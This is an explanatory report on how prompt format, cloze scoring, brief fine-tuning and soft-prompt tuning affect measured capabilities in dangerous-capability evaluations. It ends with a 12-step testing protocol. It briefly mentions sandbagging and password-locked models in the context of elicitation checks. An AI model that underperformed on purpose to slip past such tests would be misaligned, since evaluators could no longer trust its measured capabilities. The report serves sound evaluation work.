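Next, they trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before testing it on GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training than newer ones.

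A second experiment supports the idea that newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at the multiple-choice format. With cloze scoring and no extra training, their advantage was only 0.8 points. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage with cloze scoring, but led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this difference, because both formats used the same questions.

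The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 maths problems surely teaches some maths as well as a format, and the researchers had no equivalent of the cloze test to separate the two. Giving every model the same training still makes the comparison fairer, but a model's score after training reflects what it can learn from those problems as well as what it already knew.

The training moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings and 4.8 in the MMLU rankings, with largest moves of 21 and 16 places. A developer choosing a base model using scores from before this training could therefore pick one that scored higher only because it had already been trained more on similar tasks.

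Training on 64,000 examples also changed how much pretraining models seemed to need before abilities appeared. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly improve. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining. After training on the examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 23 times fewer. A straight-line fit of scores against the logarithm of pretraining computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

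The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities. Some researchers had attributed emergence to the use of accuracy, because it gives no credit for a near miss. Cloze scoring gave a smoother curve even with accuracy. A developer who uses only lettered questions to track hazardous knowledge from small models to large ones could therefore see nothing for a long time and then a sudden rise, even though the knowledge had been growing all along.

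Equal training is expensive for a tester, and suitable data may not exist. For weapons-related tasks, the training set would be hazardous. In Chapman's chess experiments, training on a poor layout did not bring the chat model up to the level of the completion model, which is another reason for caution.

### Learning a format instead of choosing one

Soft-prompt tuning is a much lighter kind of training. A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors, which needn't correspond to any words, placed in front of the question. The tester adjusts these vectors using examples with known answers and leaves the model itself unchanged.

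In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) trained ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples, and tested seven models on seven datasets. The vectors contain about 0.0006% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model. Erkan writes in a blog post about the paper that training takes about a minute and a half for a model of that size.

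One example in the post is a GSM8K problem about seashells whose answer is 16. The base model works this out correctly, then repeats the question and gives a wrong answer. The scoring program requires the reply to end with "#### 16", so the model gets no credit. With the soft prompt, the model writes the answer in the required form and stops.

Erkan and colleagues measured knowledge separately from format. They tested knowledge by ranking the options by probability on multiple-choice tests, and by having another model check whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply on open questions. During tuning, use of the correct format rose to 90–100% while knowledge scores stayed flat, which is good evidence that so little training teaches the format and not the subject. Base models' scores after tuning also predicted the ranking of the finished, instruction-tuned models better than their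 scores from ordinary prompts did, whether or not those prompts included examples.

Part of that advantage comes from the strict scoring. With ordinary prompts, many base models scored close to zero because their replies didn't match the required string. A tester who uses a lenient grader, or who compares the probabilities of fixed options, has less need for a soft prompt.

The flat knowledge scores also mean this kind of tuning does not bring out knowledge that other methods miss. A soft prompt trained for a different goal might. The forum post *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* describes training one on ordinary web text, which made a small chat model behave like a plain text predictor again. If this works on larger models, a tester could apply it to the tuned Gemma 3 27B and check whether it recovers any of the lake areas. This would test pretraining-like format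 more thoroughly than any single sentence could.

### What it costs to take the best score

Testing a model in many formats and reporting the highest score makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% in each of eight formats, and the tester uses 200 different questions for each. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

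or 3.5 percentage points. By luck, some scores will be above 60% and some below it, and the tester reports the luckiest. With *k* formats, *n* questions for each and accuracy *p*, the average overshoot is about

$$m_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *m_k* is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.25 for 50. Eight formats therefore overshoot by about 4.9 points and fifty by 7.8, though no format is any better than the others.

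Using the same questions in every format reduces the problem. An easy set of questions then raises all eight scores, so it doesn't favor any one format. If the scores in any two formats correlate at *ρ*, the overshoot shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 2.5 points. OLMES uses only two formats and asks the same questions in both, usually about 1,000, so it should overshoot by less than one point.

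Held-out selection removes the bias completely. The tester chooses the best format on one set of questions and reports its score on another, so luck on the first set doesn't inflate the reported score.

The tester may still choose the wrong format. Suppose one of the eight has a true accuracy of 65% and the others 60%. With 200 separate questions for each format, the tester will pick the best one only about half the time, and the reported score will average a little under 63%, about two points below the best format's true accuracy. Held-out selection therefore prevents exaggeration but can leave some under-elicitation, which can be reduced by using more questions in the first set.

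The International Network recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning the prompt, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and they suit large tests better than small ones. If a test has 200 questions, a final set of 50 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, which could easily distort the score more than the bias that a separate set removes. For a small test, it is better to choose the format on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every question then counts towards the result, and none is scored with a format it helped to choose.

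### What official guidance asks for

METR wrote its elicitation guidelines mainly for tests of autonomous agents. It tells testers to improve the model's performance on a development set of tasks, then run it on a separate test set. If several tuned versions of the model or its agent software exist, testers should use the best-performing one. They should also repair spurious failures and, before the final test, address all other major types of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing.

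Besides spurious and real failures, METR has a category for trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task could cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could lead to mistakes on other tasks. Testers may correct trade-offs during the final test, or try to fix them beforehand and count any that remain as real. Better performance in one format fits this category well, because the format that brings out a fact may be useless for a long task.

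At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. METR also suggests running the procedure on a well-understood reference model, and perhaps on a password-locked one, to see whether it gives sensible results.

In its protocol, AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test answers from leaking into training, and report both positive and negative results. It also asks them to try every prompting technique that could improve performance. In the protocol's public summary, AISI mentions having several copies of a model debate each other.

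None of this guidance from METR, AISI or the International Network recommends trying an unfinished document in place of a question, testing a base model or comparing string probabilities. METR's first step is instead to train the model to follow instructions, which makes sense for agents. The Network comes closest when it advises testers to adjust a prompt's formatting to suit the model and to watch for badly configured chat templates. A broad instruction to exhaust prompting techniques could include completion formats, but a tester who has never seen format make a large difference may not think to try them.

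According to the International Network, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, requires more generally that evaluations demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in the real world. A score that drops by 20 points in another layout is weak evidence of real-world performance unless the tester can explain why the first layout is the relevant one.

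Developers sometimes use string probabilities even though no rule requires it. The Beam report of November 2026, for instance, scored hazardous chemistry questions by likelihood. Such voluntary use makes a shared standard more useful, because without one readers have to work out which method each developer chose.

### Access to weights and probabilities

Outside testers can't run all of these tests through an ordinary chat interface. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access also gives the tester some information from inside the model, including the log probabilities of output tokens, and lets them train the model on their own data. White-box access adds full access to the model's internal states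 and its gradients, which training uses to adjust the model.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| A reworded chat question | The ordinary interface |
| An unfinished document for the tuned model | An interface that accepts text without a chat template |
| The same document for the base model | The version saved at the end of pretraining |
| Cloze scoring | The probability of any string the tester supplies |
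| Equal training | Fine-tuning on the tester's data |
| Soft-prompt tuning | Gradients, or a developer who runs the tuning |

A developer could let testers use a base model without revealing any probabilities, since Charnock and colleagues count access to versions from different points in training as black-box access. Cloze scoring needs grey-box access, because the tester needs the probability of every option, including ones the model would almost never write. Log probabilities of output tokens are not enough, since they cover only what the model writes. The grey-box list also includes logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token, and a tester can use these to work out the probability of any option, one token at a time. Sampling is a poor substitute, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 replies.

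Developers have reason to be careful about sharing a model's probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of its design, such as its internal dimensions. A developer could instead run the cloze test itself and return only one total for each option. This would probably reveal much less, but testers would have to trust the developer's calculation or find a way to audit it.

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term precisely. In Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, grey-box access matches what the Code calls the state of the art. They also report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, testers are likely to rely on formats they already have.

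### A protocol for format testing

The protocol below is for a test of dangerous knowledge with a threshold that triggers safeguards. A developer or an outside tester could use it, and each step includes its reason.

1. Before running anything, write down the decision that the test will inform, the threshold and the formats to try. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for such pre-registration. It prevents a tester from adding or dropping formats until the score is convenient. This step rests on judgment and on practice in other sciences.

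2. Keep the questions, the model version and the grading criteria the same in every format, and have people check a sample of the grades. The evidence for this is strong. Scoring programs gave near-zero marks to models that had merely used the wrong label or layout.

3. Give the model a very easy test in each format, such as the question about the colour of corn. If it fails, the format is unsuitable and a low score in it says little about knowledge. This also rests on evidence, from several models that knew the answer but could not produce its letter.

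4. Vary the kind of document before varying the punctuation. A reasonable minimum is a chat question with room for reasoning, a lettered question, cloze scoring, a completion with worked examples and an unfinished article or report. Large gaps in chess and multiple-choice tests support this step. It is a matter of judgment that hazardous tasks need the same treatment, since nobody has measured the gap for them.

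5. Run the base model as well if the test depends on recalling facts, and a helpful-only model if the tuned one refuses. The evidence for the base model comes mainly from lake areas and a few other relations in a small number of models. But the extra run is cheap compared with the cost of missing a dangerous ability.

6. Choose the best format on one set of questions and report its score on another, or swap halves if there are few questions. The calculation above is enough to justify this step. The number of formats is a judgment about cost.

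7. Train the model briefly on similar harmless questions if access allows, then test it again. Experiments with equal training and with sandbagging models support this, although training can also teach the subject. A control model that lacks the knowledge shows how large that effect is.

8. Match the formats to what a real user could do. *when does capability elicitation bound risk* describes the tester as a stand-in who should be at least as dangerous as the user. Someone with downloaded weights can try every format, while a customer of a chat service may have no way to remove the template. If weights could leak, the tester should assume the first case. How likely that is remains a judgment.

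9. Compare the threshold with the top of the margin of error, not with the score itself. A model that scores 57% on 400 held-out questions has a 95% interval of about 52% to 62%, so a threshold of 60% would still trigger the safeguards. This rule is a judgment that a false alarm costs less than a missed danger. The threshold must also come from the same format, or from human experts who took the test in that format.

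10. Report the score in every format, including those that did badly, with the exact prompts, template markers, normalisation, number of formats tried and share of refusals. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for reporting a model's version and settings. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, notes that the writing style of prompts can decide a result, but advises testers to keep hazardous questions private. They can publish the template with a harmless question in it. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor is good evidence that most papers leave out such details.

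11. If the purpose is also to compare models, publish a second score from one fixed set of formats, averaged over all of them. Sclar and colleagues' finding that a change of format can reverse two models' order supports the average. Which formats belong in the set is a judgment, and testers should keep the set unchanged for as long as they want to compare new models with old ones.

12. Ask a second team to beat the best score with a format the first team did not try. METR's proposal for a second team is an informed guess, but it directly tests the claim that no easy improvement remains.
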